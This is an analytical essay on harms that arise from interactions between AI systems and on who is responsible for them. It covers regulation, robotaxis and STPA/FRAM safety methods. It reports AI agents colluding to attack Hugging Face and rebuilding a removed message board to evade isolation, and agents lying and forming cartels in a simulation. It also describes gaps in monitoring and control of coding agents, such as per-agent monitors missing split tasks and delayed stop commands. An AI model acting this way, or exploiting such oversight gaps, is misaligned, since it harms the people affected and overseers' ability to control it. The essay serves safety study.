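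Communication might also help. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the idea with two countries' cyber defence systems. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately, and either outcome is stable. Each system should wait if it is confident that the other will, so a credible promise to wait would be enough. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had also found conditions under which a defending agent facing an attacker can be made to accept oversight.

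The proof shows that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee that a group will accept correction. It does not predict how often groups of real agents would refuse correction, because language models do not necessarily choose by calculating expected values.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed the attack to a swarm of its own agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

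Some of the agents' recorded reasoning looks like conformity bias. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were already attacking. They also used techniques that other agents had shared, so the group may have succeeded where a single agent would have failed. Anderson, who like Hammond works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, takes the incident as a sign that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups.

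The incident is weak evidence for that claim, because the agents were not individually safe. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson acknowledges this, and adds that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but nobody has reported what the same agents would have done without the messages, so it is impossible to tell how many of the other 700 were influenced by their peers.

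A hazard list that drew the system boundary around each of the 1,200 tests would have had no entry for agents recruiting each other, because the tests were supposed to be isolated. Anderson reports that OpenAI once removed the agents' message board without recognising it, and that the agents later rebuilt it. The UK's AI Security Institute also found Mythos 5 agents coordinating across test runs, so OpenAI was not the only organisation to assume that its tests were isolated.

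People can also cause harm by deliberately combining parts that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had divided a spying campaign into small tasks and given them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked innocent enough to pass Anthropic's checks. This is a better example of acceptable parts making a harmful whole, but the harm came from the hackers' plan rather than from the agents influencing each other.

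### How much a group adds to the danger

If groups of agents were much more capable than the same agents working separately, tests of single agents would badly underestimate what the groups can do. Anthropic compared the two in a search for security weaknesses in 15 open-source software projects. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The team found 266 weaknesses using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

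The team found about 9.9 weaknesses per million tokens, and the separate agents found about 3.2. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core of each project, and about half of the team's findings came from elsewhere. Anthropic judges that the team and the separate agents found about the same number of core weaknesses per token.

This comparison may be unfair to the team, because it still counts tokens the team spent outside the core. Being free to choose where to look may be an advantage of working as a team, or the separate agents might have done just as well with the same freedom. The two methods found only 12 weaknesses in common, so each missed many that the other found. Anderson argues that coordination matters more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond, but the experiment did not test this.

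The evidence on whether harmful ideas spread between agents is also mixed. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that this spread is currently easy to mitigate, but he suspects that the ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to reproduce in a simulation. Another 2026 study by Weckbecker and colleagues examined influence through hidden associations in text, which a filter would be much less likely to catch. Anderson also cites work by Shen and colleagues, in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

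Some interaction harms can be reduced by changing the individual agent. Anthropic says that greater intelligence, or training each agent to behave well, does not guarantee good coordination. Its own results are more encouraging, since Mythos 5 did far better than older models at pooling facts and ending conflicts. Training can also make matters worse. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8, so changing one model fixed a problem that had become visible only when several agents competed.

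## Who is responsible for harms that arise between systems

Anthropic could stop its agents from forming cartels in Vending Bench Arena because it had trained them and could see what they did. Suppose instead that ten rival shops each had their own agent, and the agents all settled on the same high restocking fee. Each shop would see only its own agent charging a fee that customers paid. A competition authority might fine the shops if somebody proved collusion, but it is less clear who should have looked for the problem beforehand.

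The argument that nobody has this job goes as follows:

1. Safety laws place duties on the company that develops a model, or on the company that makes or uses a product.
2. An interaction harm comes from how several models or products affect one another, so it falls outside each company's duty.
3. No single company has enough data to find it.
4. Therefore nobody has to look for it.

The argument applies only where the systems have different owners. The shop that compensated a customer twice for a broken lamp ran both systems and lost its own money, so it had the authority, the data and a good reason to investigate.

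### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. California and New York regulate only the developers of the most powerful models. Several of these provisions do cover other systems:

| Provision | Requirement | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Makers of high-risk systems must identify known and foreseeable risks | No |
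| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must withstand errors, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" | No |
| AI Act, Annex IV | The technical file must describe links to outside hardware and software, "including with other AI systems" | No |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring after release must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems" | Not in practice |
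| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No, it starts in January 2027 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Refund agents and trading agents are not on the list of high-risk uses, and most of the Act does not apply directly to cars.

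The high-risk rules also have limits. Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. The maker of a collision avoidance device, for example, could tell crews always to follow it but could not rewrite the air traffic controllers' procedures. Article 15's clause on feedback loops ("possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations") applies only to systems that go on learning after release. The two booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, so the clause would not have covered them even if the Act treated pricing as high-risk.

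Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act limits "systemic risk" to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread widely along the value chain. A flaw in one powerful model that reaches thousands of products fits this definition well, but a harm that arises between several modest systems does not, because none of them has high-impact capabilities.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. It lists "colluding" with other AI systems and "mis-coordination or conflict" with them among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk. However, the four risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer should therefore consider collusion as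 a possible route to these harms, but could reasonably conclude that a cartel of shopping agents is not a systemic risk.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". Ten thousand incidents that each cost $200,000 would cause $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition, so most harm that accumulates slowly falls outside it. Harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" counts only if the model materially contributed to it, and even then the developer has to assess only its own model's part.

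The EU's AI Office is probably the closest thing to a body that could examine incidents across developers. It receives serious incident reports from all the developers that Article 55 covers and could compare those reports, but its powers to evaluate models and demand changes apply to one model at a time.

AI laws do place their duties on single companies, but the conclusion that nobody has to look for harms between systems is too strong. Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require some makers to study how their systems interact with others, though those makers will still see only their own side of the interaction.

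### What developers test

Developers could test for interaction harms even if no law required it, and a few have started to. Anderson looked for such tests in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. He found some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The only other multi-agent test he found in any card was Vending Bench Arena. His count dates from late August 2026, so it excludes models released since then. His foundation has an interest in finding a gap in testing, but system cards are public, so anyone can check his claim.

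Anthropic's experiments with hiring panels, rival translators and price-setting agents appeared in a research report separate from the system cards. They are more informative than anything Anderson describes in the cards. But they are less likely to be repeated for the next model, because a developer has no particular reason to redo a separate research project, while tests in a system card tend to become routine before each release.

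Monitoring has a similar gap. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor examining each agent's actions separately fails when somebody splits a harmful task among several agents. As far as he knows, all current monitoring protocols examine agents separately.

The Hugging Face incident is a difficult case for the argument that harms between systems are missed because no one is responsible for them, since OpenAI ran all of the agents and could have read their messages. Responsibilities can also go unassigned inside an AI company, but here one company had both the authority and the data and still missed the danger. Assigning responsibility for a harm therefore helps only if the responsible organization knows it should look for it.

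### The dispute over San Francisco's robotaxis

Four organisations share responsibility for what Waymo's cars do in San Francisco:

| Organisation | Responsible for | Information it has |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its cars and passengers | Its own records of stops |
| City of San Francisco | Emergency services, buses and traffic | Emergency calls and staff reports |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Paid passenger service | Waymo's confidential reports on stops, and filings from both sides |
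| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Whether the cars can drive safely on public roads | Permit applications that state where and in what conditions the cars will drive |

After the December 2025 blackout, the commission asked robotaxi companies and others how the stranded cars had affected emergency services. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, asked the commission to work with the DMV on new requirements. Each company would have to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the affected agencies, and update the plan as its fleet or service area grew. On request, it would also have to join drills and tell local authorities how many of its cars had stopped, where and for how long.

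The city links plans to fleet size on the grounds that the risk to the whole street network grows with the number of cars. The invented queue of confirmation requests supports this, since the wait grew much faster than the fleet. Doubling both the staff and the cars would keep the wait at about eight minutes but leave about 332 cars standing in the streets instead of 166. A good plan would therefore have to add assistants and either limit the number of stopped cars or provide a way to clear them.

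Waymo argued that the blackout raised no issue for the rulemaking. It had already made improvements, and its filing describes round-the-clock incident managers and more than 100 specialists on call. Waymo eventually disclosed its total number of stops for 20 December, but still claims confidentiality for its regular reports. The city therefore doesn't know where the stops happened or how long each one lasted. SFMTA wants these details so that planners can see, for example, whether a robotaxi depot is too close to a critical city facility.

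Each side lacked information that the other had. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city had recorded at least four incidents of them moving stranded autonomous vehicles. The two counts may use different definitions. The city admits that its records miss many incidents because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

This supports the claim that no single company has enough data to find an interaction harm. But the commission had much of the information it needed from both sides, because it receives Waymo's detailed reports and had asked the city for its account. The greater difficulty was deciding whether the effect of a robotaxi fleet on a city's emergency services was the commission's business.

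The question of responsibility came up when Waymo applied to expand into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency protested that Waymo's cars could block streets and trolley tracks, and pointed to the San Francisco blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August. Commission staff replied that the protest was outside their authority, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. They left road safety to the DMV and wider policy to the rulemaking.

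In May the staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption, and they accepted its description of its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders. Waymo's answer also covered public safety, but the plan under review was for passengers, not for other people a disruption could harm, such as someone waiting for a delayed ambulance.

On 4 September, Matthew Baker, the commissioner in charge of the rulemaking, proposed a set of rules in *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026). The proposal covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports and new types of vehicle, but not emergency plans or data about stops. It would require companies in more of the state's programmes to publish where they operate, at what times, on which types of road, at what speeds and in what weather. The list omits the number of cars and the number of remote assistants, the two figures that determined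 how long the queue grew on 20 December.

The proposal's omission of disaster planning is not a refusal to address it, because the proposal has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it, and the rulemaking would stay open afterwards. But the city had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority, and the commission turned to administrative questions first.

The DMV has the clearest power over road safety. After the blackout, the DMV said it was discussing emergency response with robotaxi companies and drafting standards for remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail. Koopman said regulators would be derelict if they did not demand some proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

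The California DMV acted quickly in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from every freeway in the state because the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. This is a fault in how a car behaves, and an engineer could reproduce it with one car on a test track. Regulators have found it much easier to act on this kind of fault than on the combined effect of hundreds of cautious cars.

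*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials renewed their calls for cities to have more power after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. The commission has previously declined to give cities a veto, which Waymo says would have created a patchwork of local rules. That objection is fair, since a single taxi ride can cross several cities, but San Francisco's requests for data and joint exercises do not depend on a veto.

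California already has one rule that covers a whole fleet. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that city officials expect Waymo to comply with AB 1777, a state law on how autonomous vehicles behave around emergencies. Since July 2026, the law has required a company to direct its cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's message. On the evening of the blackout, a city dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message telling robotaxi companies to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue. The law sets a time limit that the city and the company can both measure, and it does not require Waymo to foresee every way its cars could obstruct a fire crew.

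The authority is also using a federal grant to develop joint emergency protocols, and San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo to take part. Such voluntary work can start sooner than a new rule, but SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best while waiting for a permit decision.

### How finance assigns system-wide risk

In the 2008 financial crisis, banks that had looked safe individually turned out to hold similar assets and depend on the same nervous lenders. The EU responded by creating the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the financial system as a whole. The board can request data from national and European supervisors and issue warnings and recommendations, but it cannot give orders to a bank. Those who receive a recommendation must follow it or explain why they have not.

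*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the board's scientific committee, lists five usual sources of systemic risk in finance. Three describe relations between institutions: common exposures, interconnectedness and a lack of substitutes. The other two are borrowing and liquidity mismatches, which arise when a bank's lenders can demand their money back faster than the bank can sell its assets. A supervisor using this list routinely looks for harms that arise from interactions between institutions, because the list does not start from the parts of any one bank.

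The report also ranks the features of AI that could make these risks worse. Difficulty in monitoring AI systems comes first, then dependence on a few providers, and then the use of similar models. Similar risk rules may also belong on the list, since they caused more market-wide selling than similar models did in Kohli's simulation.

This arrangement also has a limit when it comes to AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the main AI developers lie outside the authority of financial supervisors, and that many enforcement procedures depend on identifying a legally responsible person. Existing AI rules mostly protect individuals, and may not go far enough on systemic risk. Even a body responsible for a whole system has to set the system's boundary somewhere, and harm can start outside it. For example, a failed AI system in a power grid or telephone network could stop digital payments and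 quickly become a financial crisis, although no financial supervisor oversees the grid.

Their proposals include stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and labels on financial products that use AI. They also suggest making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk, and giving supervisors more staff and technical skill. They acknowledge that all these ideas need further analysis.

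Financial regulators have gone further with technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial companies must keep a register of their technology contracts. For important services, the register must also cover key subcontractors. If ten banks' chatbots all depended on one developer's model, as the ten shops' refund agents did, a supervisor would have to collect all ten registers to see the shared dependence.

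European supervisors used these registers to designate 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and fine it for withholding information. Their recommendations are not binding, but national authorities can require banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier that ignores a serious risk. The threat of losing its banking customers would give a cloud company a strong reason to comply.

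Britain has a similar regime, under which regulators can make rules for critical suppliers and give them directions, but only after the Treasury has designated them. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

The Bank of England has also looked for harmful interactions directly. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds how they would respond to the same sudden market shock, then combined their answers. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that said they would be unwilling to lend. Neither the funds nor the banks could have found this mismatch from their own plans alone.

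These arrangements depend on a legal right to collect comparable data from every firm and on a body whose job is to combine the data. Most AI markets have neither. The arrangements' effect on the safety of finance is hard to measure because supplier oversight is new and nobody can observe any crises it prevents. A contract register, like any supplier map, can also show concentration but not correlation.

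### Whether liability and insurance could do the job

One reply to the argument that nobody is responsible for these harms is that courts can assign responsibility without a new regulator. A company that has to pay for harm its system helps to cause has a reason to look for that harm wherever it arises. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's false promise without needing a special law on chatbots.

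The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products released after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of "other products that can be expected to be used together with" it, so a company could no longer defend itself simply by showing that its product worked well alone. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

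Liability works best when one person suffers a large loss with a traceable cause. It would have done little for the blackout, since San Francisco itself cannot easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. It also works badly for small, widespread harms. If agents at ten shops each wrongly refuse 1,000 refunds of $20, customers lose $200,000, but hardly anyone will sue over $20. Cecchetti and colleagues add that uncertainty over who is liable for AI's actions could become a systemic risk if a major provider suddenly lost an important case.

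Insurers could fill some of this gap because they see claims from many companies. An insurer that might have to pay 100 clients at once has a strong reason to ask whether they all depend on the same model. But it can instead protect itself by refusing to cover AI losses or by capping payouts, which leaves the risk with its clients. It also has little reason to investigate harm to people who will never make a claim against its clients, such as most of the drivers stuck behind a robotaxi.

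A different objection is that no company could meet a duty to prevent every interaction harm. Profnath could not have known bordeebook's pricing rule, and no company can examine every group of systems that its own might join. A law that held each company responsible for all such harms would probably create a lot of paperwork but uncover few hazards.

This is a good argument against an unlimited duty, but San Francisco did not ask for one. A company can report its stops, answer a hotline, cap its prices or take part in an exercise without knowing what every other system will do. A public body can then combine the reports and look for problems that no single company could see.

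Leaving this second job to the companies would sometimes be dangerous as well as difficult. If ten rival shops shared their agents' pricing rules to check for a feedback loop, they could easily use the same information to fix prices. A regulator could collect the rules in confidence and run the check without showing any shop what its rivals planned to charge.

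## Techniques that model control and everyday work

A regulator that had collected ten shops' pricing rules would learn little by checking each one for faults, since all ten might work exactly as their owners intended. An analyst using STPA instead asks who or what gives commands, and on what information. An analyst using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks how everyday work varies, and what happens when several activities vary at once.

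### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. Define the purpose. The analyst lists the losses that the people concerned will not accept, draws the system boundary, and names the hazards that could lead to those losses in the worst surroundings.
2. Draw the control structure. This diagram shows the controllers, the commands they give, the processes they control and the feedback they receive.
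3. Find the unsafe control actions. The analyst takes each command in turn and asks when it could create a hazard.
4. Find the loss scenarios. The analyst works out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect.

The boundary in step 1 should include whatever the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material but not which way the wind blows, so the release is a hazard and the wind is part of the surroundings. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards at first. No hazard should name a single part, because an entry such as "brake failure" makes it easy to overlook other reasons an aircraft might not stop.

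In step 2, a controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, and its height in the diagram shows its authority. Each controller has rules for choosing commands and a "process model", which is its picture of whatever it controls. A wrong process model can lead to an accident, as when the Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still in the air. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a problem, such as two controllers that can give conflicting orders to the same aircraft.

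Step 3 uses four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to two AI agents that manage the shop's lamps:

| How the command is unsafe | Stock agent orders lamps | Price agent cuts the price |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The shelves are nearly empty, but the agent orders nothing | Unsold lamps pile up at full price |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The agent orders more lamps than the shop can sell | The agent starts a sale when lamps are scarce |
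| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order misses the supplier's weekly deadline | The discount starts before the extra lamps arrive |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A standing order continues after the lamp goes out of fashion | The discount continues after the surplus has gone |

The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete, but that claim covers only the forms an unsafe command can take. The analyst still has to identify the situations in which a command would be unsafe. For example, an automatic brake command is correct after landing but dangerous during take-off, and the analyst can't tell which applies from the command alone.

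STPA is also a worst-case method. The analyst records an unsafe command even if a safeguard would usually catch it, and does not estimate how likely it is.

### Two agents that lose money together

Suppose each lamp costs the shop $20. The shop sells 100 lamps a week at $30, or 200 a week at $18. Every Monday, the stock agent orders enough lamps to bring the stock up to the previous week's sales, and they arrive the same day. The shop has little storage space, so the price agent then chooses the highest price at which the whole stock should sell by Sunday.

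The loss to avoid is financial, and the obvious hazards are empty shelves and unsold lamps. In the control structure, the two agents are side by side above the lamps, with a manager above them. The stock agent receives the number of lamps sold and the number left. The price agent receives the number in stock. Neither agent sends the other anything.

The diagram prompts a question for step 4. The stock agent uses last week's sales as its measure of demand, but the price agent can change those sales, and the stock agent gets no feedback about prices. To see whether this matters, suppose the supplier delivers 100 extra lamps by mistake, so that one week starts with 200:

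| Arrangement | Stock in week 1 | Stock in week 2 | Price in week 2 | Profit in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent with a fixed price | 200 | 100 | $30 | $1,000 |
| Price agent with fixed deliveries of 100 | 200 | 100 | $30 | $1,000 |
| Both agents | 200 | 200 | $18 | −$400 |

Either agent alone returns the shop to normal within a week, but the two together never do. The price agent cuts the price to $18 and sells all 200 lamps, so the stock agent orders another 200, and the price agent cuts the price again. The shop loses $400 every week because of a single delivery error.

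Leveson and Thomas expect the later steps to add entries to the first list of hazards. The new entry here would be "the shop replaces lamps that sold only because of its own discount". An analyst who examines only the stock agent would take the price as given and see that the shop sells every lamp it orders. Another who examines only the price agent would take deliveries as given and see that the surplus sells every week, so neither would have a reason to list this hazard.

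A careful analyst of the price agent might still forbid sales below cost. If sales rise in a straight line as the price falls, the two agents would then settle at $20, selling about 183 lamps a week for no profit. The minimum price would limit the damage but leave the loop running. The loop would end if the stock agent were told which weeks had a discount, so that it could leave them out of its forecast.

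The STPA diagram shows two controllers acting on the same lamps with no link between them, but analysts can still miss this hazard if they don't ask whether the missing link matters.

### Gaps in published safety plans

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA, FRAM and a third method to a much larger case, an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They reconstructed a generic company from real AI developers' published documents and current law. This company already has automated monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for at least some agents. They asked how people might still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Mylius had earlier applied STPA to an AI control scenario and paid more attention to the theft of intellectual property.

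The third method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), comes from a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst reads a description of how people intend to run the system and asks three questions:

- Does each control loop have all its parts, including feedback?
- Has somebody taken on each safety responsibility?
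- Do the controllers coordinate?

Carlucci and colleagues described 21 control relationships using safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and legislation, because AI companies do not publish such a description themselves. Where the sources lacked information, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

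The first stage produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Many concerned whether a control is strong enough, for instance whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. The most striking gaps were four control actions that the documents describe without naming anyone to carry them out:

- keeping the rules on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires;
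- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's work when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, if the threat is imminent, within 24 hours.

The companies may well have people who do all four. Carlucci and colleagues say so themselves, and claim only that outsiders cannot check.

The documents describe the mechanisms that limit an agent's access and commands, but they also leave out who decides those limits and who reviews them later. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, and nobody in the published structure is responsible for reviewing the changes together. The shop's managers had the same problem when they approved 12 small changes to the refund policy.

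Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name an executive who can let staff use a model before its full audit, but nobody with the matching power to withdraw it. The study's own list of control relationships does give this executive decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, but the documents name nobody who can withdraw a model already in use.

### Valid commands that arrive too late

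For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues modelled a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent as controllers, with the company's code as the main process under control. They examined seven commands, found 22 ways in which they could be unsafe, and traced the causes to 35 general types of loss scenario.

The main example is a stop command that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. The command is correct and the mechanism works. The delay can come from the company's slow procedure for approving a shutdown or from a warning waiting in a queue. The air traffic controller's order over Überlingen was a late command of the same kind.

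According to the public documents, a person typically reviews flagged activity about 30 minutes after the agent's session ends, but some sessions last for hours or a whole day. If an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour session, seven and a half hours could pass before that review. Some other safeguards block risky actions immediately, and human reviewers normally check code before it joins the shared codebase. The later review therefore matters most for harm that these safeguards miss.

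Several other causes on the list are organisational, and a test of the model would not reveal them. The engineer and the safety team can both stop the agent in this structure, so one controller may leave a problem to the other. Someone may know the safe action but expect to suffer personally for taking it. A false alarm can make people slower to issue or obey the next stop command.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

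FRAM, which Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, is for cases where every control works roughly as intended and harm still builds up. The analyst divides the work into activities and describes each one by up to six aspects. The example is an employee at the shop who decides on an escalated refund claim:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it changes | The agent's summary of the claim |
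| Output | The result | A decision to pay or refuse |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The shop has confirmed who the customer is |
| Resource | What it uses | The employee's time |
| Control | What guides it | The refund policy |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | The shop promises a reply within two days |

The analyst then links the output of each activity to the input, control or another aspect of the next. The agent's summary, for example, connects its work to the employee's. For each output, the analyst asks how much its precision and timing normally vary.

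Harm can follow when several activities vary in the same direction. On a busy Monday, the agent's summary leaves out a detail, the employee reads it quickly, and a policy update arrives an hour late. Each of these happens often and usually does no damage, because the next person or program makes up for it. When all three coincide, the shop pays a claim it should have refused. Hollnagel calls this "functional resonance".

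Carlucci and colleagues divided work with the coding agent into six activities. Four are the daily work: a developer directs the agent, the agent writes code, automated checks and people decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious behaviour. The other two supply the computing infrastructure and set the company's rules. The researchers then asked what would happen if several activities stayed at the acceptable end of their normal range at the same time, and described four patterns:

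| Pattern | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Correlated drift of safeguards | The same pressures loosen several safeguards over weeks and months |
| Sudden mismatch after a model change | A new model behaves differently overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one |
| Saturation of the codebase | The agent's past work becomes the standard for judging its new work |
| Review anchored by the agent's explanation | The reviewer reads what the agent says the code does and then looks for confirmation |

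Drift is the pattern that a review of single safeguards is most likely to miss. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and tiredness with false alarms, and so reduce the margin of safety. The same company rules also govern all four daily activities, so if the rules fall out of date, all four weaken at once.

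In a hypothetical system with three independent checks that each miss 10% of faulty changes, one faulty change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate rises to 20%, eight in 1,000 get past, so doubling the individual miss rates multiplies the combined miss rate by eight.

Saturation is a feedback loop. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, and its accepted code becomes part of what it reads next time. Over some months, the tests and documentation that people use to judge its work also come to reflect its earlier choices, including any consistent bias.

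In the anchored review, the reviewer no longer forms an independent judgement because the code and the explanation arrive together. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this by giving some reviewers the code before the explanation.

### What public documents cannot show

These four patterns are hypotheses, because Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs in a real company. FRAM is meant for work as people actually do it, which an analyst learns by observation, but they had only published accounts of how the work should happen. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was ordinary software quality management.

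They also declined to rank their findings by likelihood or severity. This was sensible, since they had no incident records to estimate either from, but it makes the results less useful. A company with time to fix three problems would have to use its own data to choose from about 50 gaps, 35 types of loss scenario and four patterns.

Two of FRAM's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. The first is that machines are steady and people are variable, but a coding agent's output varies about as much as a person's and appears much faster. The researchers set this assumption aside but kept the second, that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards. This is a serious limit given the Hugging Face incident, in which agents rebuilt a message board after the company had removed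 it, which goes beyond ordinary variation in how they do their jobs.

The study also used one language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and another to group them, and the researchers checked the results. They describe the lists as candidates that may be incomplete. A language model might well miss the same things as the agent under analysis.

Companies could test much of this without new theory. Carlucci and colleagues propose regularly reporting how much agent activity the monitoring covers, how long people take to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules there are and how old they are. The public would see only summaries, because the details could help an attacker, and an auditor would see the full data in confidence.

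### Several controllers and no one in charge

All of these analyses concern one company. Even within a company, STPA helps less with controllers that have to cooperate than with a chain of command. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel may make wrong assumptions about each other, but the four ways STPA lists for a command to be unsafe apply to one command at a time. *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) found that existing methods offered limited guidance on coordination and extended the theory behind STPA to cover it.

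*Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes how members of a team set roles, transfer authority and help one another. Analysts can use a later extension, STPA-Teaming, to find unsafe combinations of commands, including those that arise from gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the lamp example, the analyst would consider four combinations of a large or normal order with a discount or full price. A large order at full price leaves unsold lamps, which the stock agent will allow for next Monday, but a large order with a discount keeps the loop going. Each further controller with two options doubles the number of combinations, so the analyst groups them at a more abstract level before going into detail.

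These extensions still assume that someone can identify the team's members. Barrett and colleagues note that their own use of STPA does not fully address systems with several AI agents or systems with no single controller. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025) gives an example of a system with no single controller, a line of self-driving vehicles that agree on speed and distance among themselves. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) points out that the vehicles may come from different companies. An analyst must still model the whole line before STPA can begin.

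STPA needs a control structure that somebody can draw, and this case lacked one. The analysis can start with one controller, one command and one process, so profnath could have drawn its own program and price, but not bordeebook's rule. Even if an analyst had obtained both rules, nobody had authority over both sellers, so the diagram would have had no controller to which the analyst could assign the requirement that prices stay within reason.

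Leveson and Thomas give a real example from Washington state's ferries. A car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as its designers intended. Different organizations controlled the device and the ferries, so neither would naturally have drawn both in one diagram.

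One company can still do useful work alone by treating everyone else as part of its worst-case environment. The rental company could have asked when a parked car might move for an innocent reason, and given drivers a way to restart a disabled car. This approach depends on someone thinking of the relevant case, such as a car parked on a ferry.

A public body could draw a wider diagram if it knew who was involved. Such a diagram for San Francisco would have shown, before the blackout, that emergency dispatchers had no command that would move stranded robotaxis, though it would not have given them one.

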